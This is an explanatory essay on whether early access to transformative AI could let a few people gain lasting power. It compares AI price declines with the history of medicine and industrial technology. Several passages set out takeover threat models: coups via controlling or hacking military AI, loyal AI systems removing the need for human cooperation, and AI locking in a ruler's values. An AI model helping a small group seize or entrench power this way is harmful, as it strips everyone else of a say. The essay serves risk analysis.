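# Unequal Early Access to Transformative AI and the Long-Run Concentration of Power

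## What early access means and when a lead grows

*Transformative AI* is artificial intelligence able to change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people will probably have *early access* to it, meaning they can use a capability before others can, because of price, permission or secrecy. They may also be the first to use what it helps invent, including drugs or genetic techniques that enhance healthy people. The worry is that these people, most likely the wealthy and the well connected, will use their head start to stay ahead permanently.

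The history of technology is somewhat reassuring. The first mobile phones went to executives, and billions of people now own better ones. Economists call this spread from a technology's first users to everyone else *diffusion*.

Two features of AI make the precedent less reassuring. AI can take over people's work, which frees its owner from needing their cooperation, and it can help build better AI, so a lead may reinforce itself. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from a career advice organisation, relies on both. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever directs such an undertaking needs all those people to be at least willing to work. With a large enough AI workforce, a small group could do without most of them.

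### A chain of five claims

In full, the worry runs like this:

1. The wealthy and well connected get the capability first.
2. Having it first gives them a real advantage.
3. The advantage compounds faster than diffusion erodes it.
4. The advantage turns into political power.
5. That power lasts.

*Compounding* means using the gains from a lead to widen it. For example, a firm compounds its lead when its better AI earns it extra money and it spends that money on even better AI.

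The argument fails if any one of its claims is false. Rich patients may get a medicine years before poor ones and live longer for it, but their advantage doesn't compound unless those extra years help them get the next medicine sooner. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones above it hold, would give the whole argument about 17%. That is low for an argument whose steps each sound likely, but it is not negligible given the stakes. Power could also become concentrated in other ways. 80,000 Hours describes coups by people who control or hack military AI, and a coup need not begin with anyone's wealth.

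80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay dispersed, each applying to a different step in the argument for concentration. If AI speeds up AI research only a little, no developer will keep a big lead, and advantages will stop compounding. If competition between companies stays fierce, ordinary customers will keep getting smarter models, and access will spread. And people who hold power today, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it, which could stop an economic advantage from becoming a political one.

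Five questions test the chain on any technology that some people had before others. Who got it first, and why? How long did the lead last? What did the holder gain from it? Did those gains help the holder get the next lead? What ended the lead, or made it last? The length of a lead doesn't by itself determine whether the advantage lasts, because even a twenty-year lead ends if it doesn't help its holder gain another, while a six-month lead can be extended indefinitely if each lead helps produce the next.

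### Price, permission and secrecy

The causes of early access matter because each barrier ends in a different way. Price excludes people who cannot pay, but it excludes fewer of them as costs fall. Permission excludes anyone whom a developer or government has not approved, even if they would pay, until the gatekeeper changes its mind or a rival sells the same capability to anyone. Secrecy excludes people who do not know that a capability exists, or who know but have no way to access it, until someone discloses it, steals it or discovers it independently.

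Wealth helps most directly when the barrier to access is price. When the barrier is permission, it helps to have a relationship with whoever grants it, and when the barrier is secrecy, it helps to work inside the right organisation. A billionaire may have neither, so while it is fairly clear that the wealthy get access first to things that are for sale, the claim needs an argument in other cases.

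One AI capability can pass through all of these barriers in turn. It may start in an *internal model*, which its developer uses but has not released. The developer may then give chosen partners access, and later sell the model to the public as a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Eventually an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may offer the same capability. People can then use it without the developer's permission and pay only for the computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, reported in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. That gap is a *lead time*, the calendar time between one actor getting a capability and another getting the same one.

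Access can also be unequal among people who all have some of it. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish availability (whether a person can use an AI agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents the person can run). A cheap subscription may even out availability but leave differences in quality and quantity unchanged.

### How long a poorer buyer waits

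If price is the only barrier, how long the lead lasts depends on how fast the price falls. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate this for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess. Over three years, that cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini, released at the end of January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

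A buyer whose budget is one k-th of the original price can afford the capability once the price has fallen k-fold. At 13-fold a year, that takes t years, where 13^t = k, and therefore

t = ln(k) / ln(13).

The wait is 0.9 years (2.30 / 2.56) with a tenth of the budget and 2.7 years (6.91 / 2.56) with a thousandth. Because the wait grows with the logarithm of the ratio between budgets, reducing the smaller budget by another factor of 100 adds only 1.8 years. If no other factor affected the lead, even vast inequality of wealth would produce fairly short leads.

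The calculation assumes above all that the capability is for sale. If its developer keeps a model internal for a year, a buyer with a tenth of the budget waits that year, plus any further time the price takes to fall within its budget. If the developer never sells it, falling prices help that buyer only once another company offers the same capability. The formula also holds the amount of use fixed. It gives the date when the poorer buyer can afford what the richer one first bought, but on that date a richer buyer who still has a thousand times the budget can run a thousand times as much of it.

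A constant rate is another simplification. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. If the rate slows steadily between those two values (in logarithms) and then holds, buyers just behind the leaders wait less than they would at a constant rate, and those far behind wait longer. A buyer with a tenth of the budget waits about seven months, one with a thousandth waits about 2.7 years, as at the constant rate, and one with a millionth waits about seven years instead of 5.4.

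Progress is also uneven. The 13-fold figure, which Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), expresses as 47% a quarter, is an average of very different paths. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) highlights Epoch AI's results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Costs there changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, so a buyer waiting for that capability to get cheaper would have seen almost no progress for months.

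Other researchers find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, but finds that running frontier models is becoming more expensive. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a decline of only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu's estimate differs from Roodman and Bye's largely because Zhu tracked the general level of prices, by relating the list prices of models across the market to their estimated capability, while Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price for a fixed score.

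| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Wait with a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |
| *The Price of Progress*, upper end | 10-fold | 1.0 years | 3.0 years |
| *The Price of Progress*, lower end | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years | 13.5 years |

The best-bargain measure is the right one for someone willing to switch to whichever model is cheapest, and for that person the short estimated waits look about right. They may understate the wait for practical work, because a benchmark score only approximates useful labour. When Zhu measured the price of a completed task instead of the price of text, the data did not establish any decline at constant quality. But those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they cannot refute the 13-fold figure.

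### A constant lag and a growing gap

Lead time is how long the follower waits. The *capability gap* is how much more the leader can do than the follower at a given moment. It depends on how far the leader advances during the wait, so even a short wait can leave a large gap.

A six-month lead gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/T). With a doubling every year, that factor is the square root of two, or about 1.4. With a doubling every three months, it is four, even though the lead is still six months. To keep the gap at 1.4 under the faster doubling, the follower would have to cut the lag from six months to six weeks.

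"Doubling" is a simplification here, because capability has no natural unit. Real measurements show a milder version of the effect. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. For models without that ability, the rate is 6 points a year. A six-month lag therefore spans 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower. We can't tell from the index whether a 7-point gap matters more than twice as much as a 3-point gap.

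In this example both sides improve at the same pace, and the follower gets everything the leader had, six months late. A compounding lead is worse for the follower because the lag itself grows. A leader might start out twice as capable as a follower and, thanks to better AI, double its capability every three months while the follower takes six. The follower starts six months behind. After a year the leader has multiplied its capability by sixteen and the follower by four, so the gap has grown from twofold to eightfold, and the follower now needs eighteen months to reach the leader's current level. Followers can also gain ground by copying what has worked for the leader or hiring away its staff. Which tendency prevails is an empirical question, which RAND, an American research institute, has explored in a simulation of an AI leader and a follower.

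How much a gap in AI capability hurts the follower depends on what the capability is used for. A patient whose AI system diagnoses an illness correctly is no worse off because someone else has a better system. But in a lawsuit or a war, the side with the better system wins at the other's expense. Economists call a good *positional* when its value to its holder depends on others having less of it. In positional uses, steady improvement helps a follower little if it remains behind.

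### Unequal wealth and concentrated power

Even a permanent and growing advantage might make its holders rich without giving them power over others. *Power concentration* means that a few people can make the important decisions even if everyone else resists. The mention of resistance follows the sociologist Max Weber. Stead and Hobbs also draw on Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They say an extreme case requires that AI help a few actors acquire power, that those actors use it to disempower the majority, and that the arrangement entrench itself. The last condition is *lock-in*, which means that an arrangement of power has become nearly impossible to reverse.

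Great wealth can exist without extreme concentration of power. 80,000 Hours notes that the three richest men in the world hold around $1 trillion between them, while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Power could also be concentrated without leaving anyone poor, since a small ruling group with enormously productive AI might let everyone live in comfort but give them no say in anything.

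Money could still become power by several routes. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to care about citizens whose work no longer brought in revenue. A company or country with a long enough monopoly on the best AI might come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. 80,000 Hours calls such routes speculative, and they require an economic lead much larger than any firm has now.

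Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state depend on generals and senior officials who can turn on them, and that ordinary people have had leverage because economies and armies need them. The case for lock-in is that loyal AI systems could weaken both checks. A ruler's death, which has ended many regimes, might also matter less if the AI systems running the state kept applying the ruler's values. This assumes that rulers can trust their AI systems, and a ruler who doubts that may prefer to keep relying on generals.

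Experts on AI risk consider power centralization a serious danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. Power centralization came fourth by expected severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but the top three all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. The experts who rated it estimated an 18% chance (95% interval 12% to 25%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are, and an 11% chance with pragmatic countermeasures. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm of similar gravity to institutions or rights. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power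 centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The experts rated "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as a single item, which combines two outcomes that need to be separated. An expert who expected shareholders to receive most of the gains and one who feared a permanent dictatorship would both have scored it high. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their panelists were specialists in AI risk with no track record in forecasting, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than the best forecasters do. The 18% is therefore better evidence of how worried the panel was than of how likely the harm is.

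## Costly medicines: who got them first and for how long

If early access to a valuable technology tended to produce lasting power, there should be examples in medicine. For centuries rich people have bought treatments that others couldn't afford, and the treatments that worked kept them alive. The barrier was usually price, though in some cases a patent holder or a government also had to give permission.

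### The English aristocracy pulls ahead

Before about 1750, wealth seems to have added surprisingly little to life expectancy. The economist Angus Deaton cites records of Britain's ducal families, the legitimate children of kings, queens, dukes and duchesses. Their life expectancy at birth was no higher than that of the general English population, and sometimes lower. It then rose while everyone else's stayed roughly flat. By 1850–74, the aristocrats could expect to live about 20 years longer, according to a passage from Deaton in Overcoming Bias' *Historical Heresy*.

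Deaton's explanation is that money can't prolong life until there is something effective to buy. From the middle of the eighteenth century, doctors offered effective medicine in the form of variolation (deliberately giving a healthy person a mild case of smallpox to make them immune) and cinchona bark, which treats malaria. The rich could get both before other people.

Kendall, Brown and colleagues (2021) dispute this account in *Health inequality in Britain before 1750*. They separated the deaths by age and found that, before 1750, ducal children under five died at rates similar to or higher than those of other English children, but those aged 5 to 14 nearly always died at lower rates. Life expectancy at birth hides the older children's advantage because deaths in infancy pull the average down sharply. On this reading, the rich were already healthier in most respects, but something was killing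 their youngest children.

Kendall and colleagues blame the custom of hiring wet nurses for deaths among young aristocratic children. Breastfeeding suppresses fertility, so aristocratic mothers who didn't nurse became pregnant again almost every year, and babies born in quick succession are more likely to die. Around 1750 the physician William Cadogan helped make maternal breastfeeding fashionable among the affluent, and deaths among young ducal children dropped steeply. If that explanation is right, this is hardly a case of early access, because the aristocrats gained largely by taking up what poor mothers had always done from necessity.

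As further evidence, Kendall and colleagues note that death rates at ages 5 to 14 didn't improve after 1750, as they should have if new medicines were responsible. But where smallpox was common, it killed mostly very young children, so variolation could have saved many lives without changing death rates at older ages. Adult aristocrats also began to live longer in the eighteenth century, and breastfeeding can explain that only for mothers. Ducal women did gain more than ducal men, which fits the breastfeeding theory. The records are probably too poor to settle the matter. Parish registers follow only families that stayed in one place, and dukes were unusual even among the rich, since they often married relatives and were more likely to be executed.

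*The Legacy of Longevity* (2020), which covers 1500 to 2016, puts the great fall in mortality among elites about 100 years before the same fall among the general public. The elites' lead in life expectancy ended around 1946, when Parliament passed the act that created the National Health Service. Free care may well have helped, but the date alone doesn't prove it. Aristocratic sons fared worse than other men in both world wars, which would have narrowed the gap even without any change in medicine. The gap has begun to reappear since the 1980s.

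### Statins and the theory of fundamental causes

Better data exist for statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that reached American patients in 1987. Virginia Chang and Diane Lauderdale used nationally representative American data on cholesterol from 1976 to 2004, covering years before and after the drugs arrived. People with higher incomes tended to have higher cholesterol in the early years but lower cholesterol by the end. Medical Xpress' *Use of statins favors the wealthy, creating new social disparities in cholesterol* (2009) reports that lipid levels (cholesterol and other fats in the blood) fell twice as much among the wealthy as among the poor.

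The reversal makes this study more persuasive than most, because richer people started out worse. If they had been healthier all along, a later advantage would be weak evidence of the drug's effect. Chang and Lauderdale also found, in a more exploratory analysis, that people with higher incomes were more likely to take statins at a given level of clinical need. But the drugs probably don't account for the whole change. *Quantifying the Contribution of Statins to the Decline in Population Mean Cholesterol* attributes only about a third of England's fall in cholesterol between 1991–92 and 2011–12 to statins. Diets may also have improved faster among rich Americans.

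Chang and Lauderdale were testing a theory that the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan proposed in 1995. It tries to explain why richer people have outlived poorer ones for centuries, even though the diseases that kill people, and the risk factors for them, have changed radically (Phelan and Link 2015). Link and Phelan argue that money, knowledge, prestige, power and useful connections help against whatever is killing people at the time. When a new remedy appears, better-off people hear of it sooner, can pay for it and have a doctor who will prescribe it. Link and Phelan call social status a *fundamental cause* of health inequality because, after the removal of a risk factor closes one gap, differences in these same resources lead to another.

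Freese and Lutfey use the theory to argue that health gaps in the United States widened over half a century in significant part because medicine improved so much.

Although a theory like this could be stretched to fit almost any advantage the rich have, it makes one prediction that could fail. Status should matter much less for diseases that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. Phelan, Link and others checked this against American death records in 2004 and found, as predicted, that status was more strongly linked to death from more preventable causes.

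The theory explains why gaps open, and *A Social History of Disease* adds an explanation of why they close. It divides the history of a disease into four stages. In the first, nobody can do anything about the disease. In the second, a remedy spreads unevenly, which creates a gap. Wider access narrows the gap in the third, and in the fourth the disease becomes rare for everyone. The epidemiologist Cesar Victora and colleagues had proposed a similar pattern in 2000, based on studies of child health in Brazil. Their *inverse equity hypothesis* holds that new health programmes reach richer families first, so inequality rises, and falls only after the rich have gained about as much as the programme can give them.

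The poor can catch up because a vaccine's benefit has a ceiling. A child already immune to measles gains nothing from more vaccine, so the richest families stop improving while others continue. *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health*, a literature review, describes several studies that predict the same narrowing of the gap as a technology spreads. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling on the usefulness of AI, so those who get it later may not catch up in this way.

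Statin use may also be unusually unequal. According to *Cholesterol treatment with statins*, there is much less evidence of disparities in the use of drugs for other common chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure. The disparities in statin use have outlasted the high prices. The main statins have been available as cheap generics (copies from other manufacturers) for years, but a low price doesn't help someone who has no regular doctor. In *Financial resources, access to care, and quality of care mediate racial disparities*, Wong, Marrast and colleagues (2024) still found racial gaps in statin use among Americans who needed the drugs to prevent further cardiovascular problems.

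### HIV drugs from $10,000 to $67 a year

In 1996 researchers at a conference in Vancouver reported that a combination of antiretroviral drugs could turn HIV from a fatal disease into a manageable condition. Patients in rich countries had the combination by the end of that year. According to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011), in 2000 it cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year, and only one in a thousand Africans with HIV was getting treatment. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* describes how UN agencies, academics and major donors argued that poor countries should spend money on prevention rather than treatment.

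The high price depended on patents, which give an inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention, usually for 20 years. A 1994 trade agreement known as TRIPS obliged members of the World Trade Organization to grant patents on medicines, which many had never done. But India had until 2005 to comply, and until then its companies could legally copy drugs patented elsewhere. They could also combine three drugs in one pill, even when a different company held the patent on each drug in rich countries.

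In early 2001 one of these companies, Cipla, offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year. Five large drug companies had started offering discounts to poor countries in May 2000, and the lowest price any of them had announced for the same combination was about $1,000. Cipla's price was roughly two thirds lower. Accounts often compare it with the original $10,000 instead, which exaggerates the size of Cipla's cut. Cipla also made its price public and offered it to every country, whereas the large companies bargained with governments one at a time.

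| Date | Price per patient per year | Seller and product |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,000–15,000 | Patent holders, standard price |
| Early 2001 | About $1,000 | Patent holders, lowest announced price for poor countries |
| Early 2001 | $350 | Cipla, same combination |
| About 2010 | $67 | Generic makers, cheapest first-line treatment |

Lower prices reached some countries before others. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* compares what a year of one three-drug treatment cost in several countries in May 2001 and May 2002. The price fell from $12,569 to $1,484 in Haiti, but only from $3,914 to $3,820 in Mexico.

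While prices fell, governments and companies fought over the law. Forty-one drug companies sued South Africa in 1998 over amendments meant to make cheap medicines easier to get. They dropped the case in April 2001 after an international outcry that the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' movement, helped create. That November, the members of the World Trade Organization adopted the Doha Declaration, which affirmed that governments could put public health ahead of strict patent enforcement. One way to do so is to issue a *compulsory licence*, which lets another manufacturer produce a patented drug and pay the patent holder a fee. More than 60 developing countries later used exceptions of this kind to buy generics on a large scale.

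Much of the money for the drugs came from the Global Fund, an international financing body, and from PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS programme. PEPFAR bought mostly brand-name drugs at first, but 't Hoen and colleagues report that generics rose from 15% of its purchases in 2005 to 89% in 2008, saving an estimated $323 million over four years. The number of people on treatment worldwide grew from 611,000 in 2000 to 21.7 million in 2017, according to *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines* (Burrone, Gotham and colleagues, 2019). UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) puts the current figure at 32.1 million, 29 million of them in developing countries.

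Antiretroviral drugs came too late for many people with HIV. The best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay concerns South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki's government resisted providing the drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues compared the number of people who got them between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* summarises their finding that more than 330,000 people died for lack of a timely programme and some 35,000 babies were born with HIV. A later model, in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, estimates that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and that a swift rollout with high uptake could have prevented 2.20 million, about 480,000 more.

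Price alone doesn't explain most of these deaths. By 2001 the drugs were cheap enough for South Africa to treat many more people than it did, but for several years the government withheld permission, which was a large part of the problem. *Antiretroviral therapy and population mortality* (Suthar and Bärnighausen, 2017) describes how the country recovered most of the life expectancy it had lost in the epidemic once treatment spread. That recovery came too late for the people who had already died, so even a temporary lead in access can do permanent harm to many of those who have to wait.

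### Lenacapavir and a sixteen-month wait

Lenacapavir is an injection that prevents HIV infection almost completely when given twice a year. Its developer, the American company Gilead, launched it for prevention in the United States in June 2025 at a list price of about $28,000 a year. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first generic only 16 months after the original (Cullinan, 2026, *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*). The generic should cost $40 a year, about one seven-hundredth of the American list price.

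The wait was short because preparations began early. Gilead gave six manufacturers royalty-free licences in October 2024, before it had approval to sell the drug for prevention anywhere. Unitaid, a public health funder, and its partners gave one of the six, Dr. Reddy's Laboratories, money and technical help to speed up its version. Gilead has since widened the licences to prepare for a once-yearly version that is still in testing (Gilead, 2026).

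UNAIDS reports that 175,000 people in nine sub-Saharan African countries had received lenacapavir by October 2026. They depended on Gilead's own product, and demand had far exceeded its supply, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026). The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) reports that the first generic doses reached Zambia in late November, with deliveries due in Uganda within days and in Zimbabwe in early 2027.

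Cheap injections alone may not be enough to start new patients, because the approved schedule also requires two tablets with the first injections and two more the next day. Generic makers have little reason to produce tablets that each patient needs only once. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports that when the campaign group asked about the tablets in November, one manufacturer said it didn't plan to make them, another was months away from applying for approval, and Gilead said the job now belonged to its licensees. Clinics could therefore have cheap injections but no approved way to start anyone on them. Money is also short, since international HIV aid fell by 18% in 2025.

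The licences cover only 120 countries, so poor people in other countries do not benefit from the $40 price.

### What brought the prices down

Ordinary market forces lower drug prices once patents expire. Mermelstein and Stevens (2021), in *TRIPS to Where?*, cite a review that found falls of 44% to 90% in rich countries within a few years of expiry, though a later Dutch study found a median fall of only 41% after four years. Because patents last 20 years, waiting for them to expire is a slow way to end a lead in access. First-line HIV drugs became 99% cheaper in about a decade, while many of their patents were still in force in rich countries.

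Competition between generic makers was the most direct cause of lower prices. The best evidence is the price of drugs that had less competition. According to *Decisions of persons, the pharmaceutical industry, and donors in disease contraction*, a year of first-line treatment in middle-income countries cost $91 in 2008, while second-line treatment, for patients whose first drugs had failed, cost $3,306. The comparison is imperfect because second-line drugs were newer and had fewer buyers, but a 36-fold difference is hard to explain without patents.

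Mermelstein and Stevens describe a review of 24 compulsory licences, after which prices fell by 66% to 74%. The studies reviewed compared prices before and after licensing, without a control group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Brazil's 2007 licence for the HIV drug efavirenz saved the country about $30 million a year, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*.

Most people with HIV in Africa could not have paid even $350, though, so it was public money that created the market in which Indian firms competed. The effect of campaigning is harder to measure, but the drug companies dropped their South African lawsuit under public pressure, and donors changed their minds about treatment after patient groups had argued with them for years. The fight may also have shortened the wait for later drugs. Soon after Gilead began selling its hepatitis C drugs, it offered a 12-week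 course in Egypt for $900, 99% below the American price. *A Revolution in Treatment for Hepatitis C Infection* suggests that drug companies had watched the long dispute over HIV drugs and decided not to repeat it.

The hepatitis C discount is an example of *tiered pricing*, in which a company charges poorer countries less for the same product. Tiered pricing is quick and doesn't require anyone to break a patent, but the company still decides which countries qualify and how much they pay.

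Patent holders give up more of that control when they license to a *patent pool*. The Medicines Patent Pool, which Unitaid set up in 2010, negotiates licences with patent holders and passes them on to generic makers, who then compete with one another. Juneja, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs*, estimate that the pool's HIV licences will have saved $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on the pool. Juneja and Gupta worked for the pool, so the estimate should be treated with some caution. Patent holders can choose not to take part, and the licences have usually covered only 90 to 100 countries. Thailand and Malaysia, which have many patients but are too rich to qualify, have had to find other ways to get the drugs. Critics also suspect that companies use voluntary licences to discourage governments from issuing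 compulsory ones.

Voluntary licences can also be slow to work. Companies licensed generic makers to produce cabotegravir, an earlier long-acting injection against HIV, but Make Medicines Affordable complains that affordable copies have still taken years to reach many countries.

All of these remedies worked on products that other firms could learn to make. A patent application has to describe the invention, and the patent eventually expires. Mermelstein and Stevens point out that trade secrets and know-how are now often a bigger obstacle to generic medicines than patents are. Trade secrets and know-how could be nearly the only obstacle to copying an internal AI model, since its developer doesn't have to publish how it was built and no law sets a date when its secrecy ends.

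### How temporary leads can sustain a lasting gap

Each of these leads ended or at least shrank, yet rich people still live longer. A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose a new remedy arrives every m years, adds b years to the life of anyone who uses it, and reaches the poor L years after the rich. At any moment there are L/m remedies that only the rich have, and so

gap in life expectancy = b × L / m.

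If a remedy that adds three months of life arrives every year and the poor get each one 20 years after the rich, the rich will always live five years longer, even though they never have a remedy to themselves for more than 20 years. Cutting the wait to ten years would halve the gap. If AI doubled the pace of medical discovery and the wait stayed the same, the gap would grow to ten years. It would then stop growing, because the poor would be gaining as fast as the rich.

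In this model, the rich get each new remedy first because they were rich to begin with. The gap is permanent, but it doesn't compound, because having one remedy doesn't help them get the next.

In the United States, the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor is very large. Using tax and death records, the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in a 2016 study that 40-year-old men in the richest 1% could expect to live 14.6 years longer than those in the poorest 1%. For women the difference was 10.1 years. The gap also grew between 2001 and 2014, as men in the top 5% gained more than two years of life expectancy and men in the bottom 5% gained about four months.

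Late access to medicines probably explains only part of the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor. Chetty and colleagues found that poor people's life expectancy varied across areas of the country with habits such as smoking, but had no significant link to their access to medical care. Illness also makes people poor, which accounts for some of the gap. Link and Phelan could reply that knowing the dangers of smoking and having the means to quit are themselves resources that reached richer people first. That seems fair, but it makes the "remedy" in the model much broader than a drug and much harder for a patent pool to spread.

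History also suggests that a gap in lifespan between elites and everyone else may not be permanent. *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run* compares the mortality of politicians in 11 countries with that of the general population. Politicians' advantage in remaining life expectancy at age 45 grew in the second half of the twentieth century, reaching a maximum of 4.4 years in the Netherlands and 7.8 in the United States. In some countries it has since narrowed, though it remains well above its level before 1950. British aristocrats had lost their advantage by the middle of the twentieth century. The size of the gap evidently depends on things societies can change, including how long the poor have to wait for costly medicines.

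### Whether longer life bought control of the next medicine

Living longer could plausibly help people get the next remedy. Wealth that grows at 4% a year more than doubles in 20 years, so someone who lives 20 years longer could end up with twice the fortune and more influence over medical research.

The ducal families are a poor example of longer life concentrating power. Much of their 20-year advantage in life expectancy came from fewer children dying in infancy, which meant more heirs to provide for rather than older and richer dukes. Estates also stay in the family, so if a duke lives to 80 instead of 60, his son inherits later, but the family's fortune doesn't obviously grow any faster. And aristocrats had no special control over the advances that followed. A drug that greatly extended healthy adult life might be different, particularly for people whose power isn't hereditary, which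 is one reason people argue so much about the ethics of life extension.

Wealth influences which medicines exist. 't Hoen and colleagues report that only 20 of 1,556 new drugs that reached the world market between 1975 and 2004 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which made up 12% of the global burden of disease. *Profits First, Health Second* quotes Marijn Dekkers, then head of Bayer, on a cancer drug for which India had issued a compulsory licence: "we developed this product for Western patients who can afford this product." Companies look for cures for the diseases rich patients have, so these patients get more than earlier access. But this influence comes from spending power they had before they took any of the drugs.

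Drug companies come closer than early patients to having an advantage that compounds, because a firm can spend the profits from one medicine on finding another. But patents expire, which limits how long any one product pays, and a rival may discover the next important drug. Owning a technology may therefore matter more for lasting advantage than being the first to use it.

With HIV, even some people whom the market had excluded gained influence. Patients taught themselves virology and trial design, pressed American regulators to move faster, and later helped change how countries apply their patent laws. They had few of the advantages that Link and Phelan list, apart from knowledge and connections they built themselves. They could also vote, sue, march and embarrass companies that cared about their reputations. These means of pressure helped end the lead in access to HIV drugs, and a sufficiently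 extreme concentration of power would take them away.

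## Industrial technology and the income gap between countries

A country can own a few tractors and still do most of its farming by hand, so economists who study industrial technology measure two things. The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The *intensity of use* is how heavily the country uses the technology after that, adjusted for the size of its economy.

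Telephones show why both the timing of adoption and the extent of use matter. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots phone calls relative to national output in the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The six curves appear to have the same shape but are shifted horizontally and vertically. A curve further to the right means that a country started later but can still reach the same level of use, while a lower curve means that it will use telephones less even in the long run.

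### Shorter lags, less equal use

The history of adoption lags, considered alone, is encouraging. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer ones faster.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon they adopt new technologies but widened in how intensively they use them. Using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries, they compared 17 rich "Western" countries with the rest. On their trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14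 years. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from 55% of the Western level to 24%.

The averages for six of the technologies, across all countries with usable estimates, show how uneven the change was:

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Intensity of use (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindle, for spinning cotton | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72% |
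| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Car | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The mule spindle reached the average country 130 years after its invention, in about 1909, and the slowest tenth of countries waited until 1950 or later. Comin and Mestieri's estimates imply that the average country used it 83% as intensively as the West (a log difference of −0.19). The internet reached the average country in only six years, but was used 47% as intensively as in the West (a log difference of −0.76). Between the two inventions, the wait fell by 95% while the shortfall in use tripled, from 17% to 53%.

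These percentages come from a model that removes the effect of national income, so they aren't counts of machines per person. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that before any such adjustment, use of a typical technology varies about five times as much across countries as income does.

The evidence that lags shrank is much stronger than the evidence that use diverged steadily. Cars have a lower figure than the internet, although they are a century older. Outside the West, a technology's date of invention explains only 11% of the variation in how intensively countries use it. Comin and Mestieri accept that the figures could reflect a single drop around 1860, though they argue that a continuous decline fits better. The spindle estimate covers only 23 countries.

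### How much of the income gap this explains

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. To see how much of this increase came from technology, Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of how long countries took to adopt new technologies, and how much they used them, into a model of economic growth. In the model, countries differ only in these two ways, and the best available technology starts improving much faster in 1765.

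A lag alone can produce a large income gap. If income in both places grows at a rate g, and one place is L years behind the other, then

ratio of incomes = e^(g × L).

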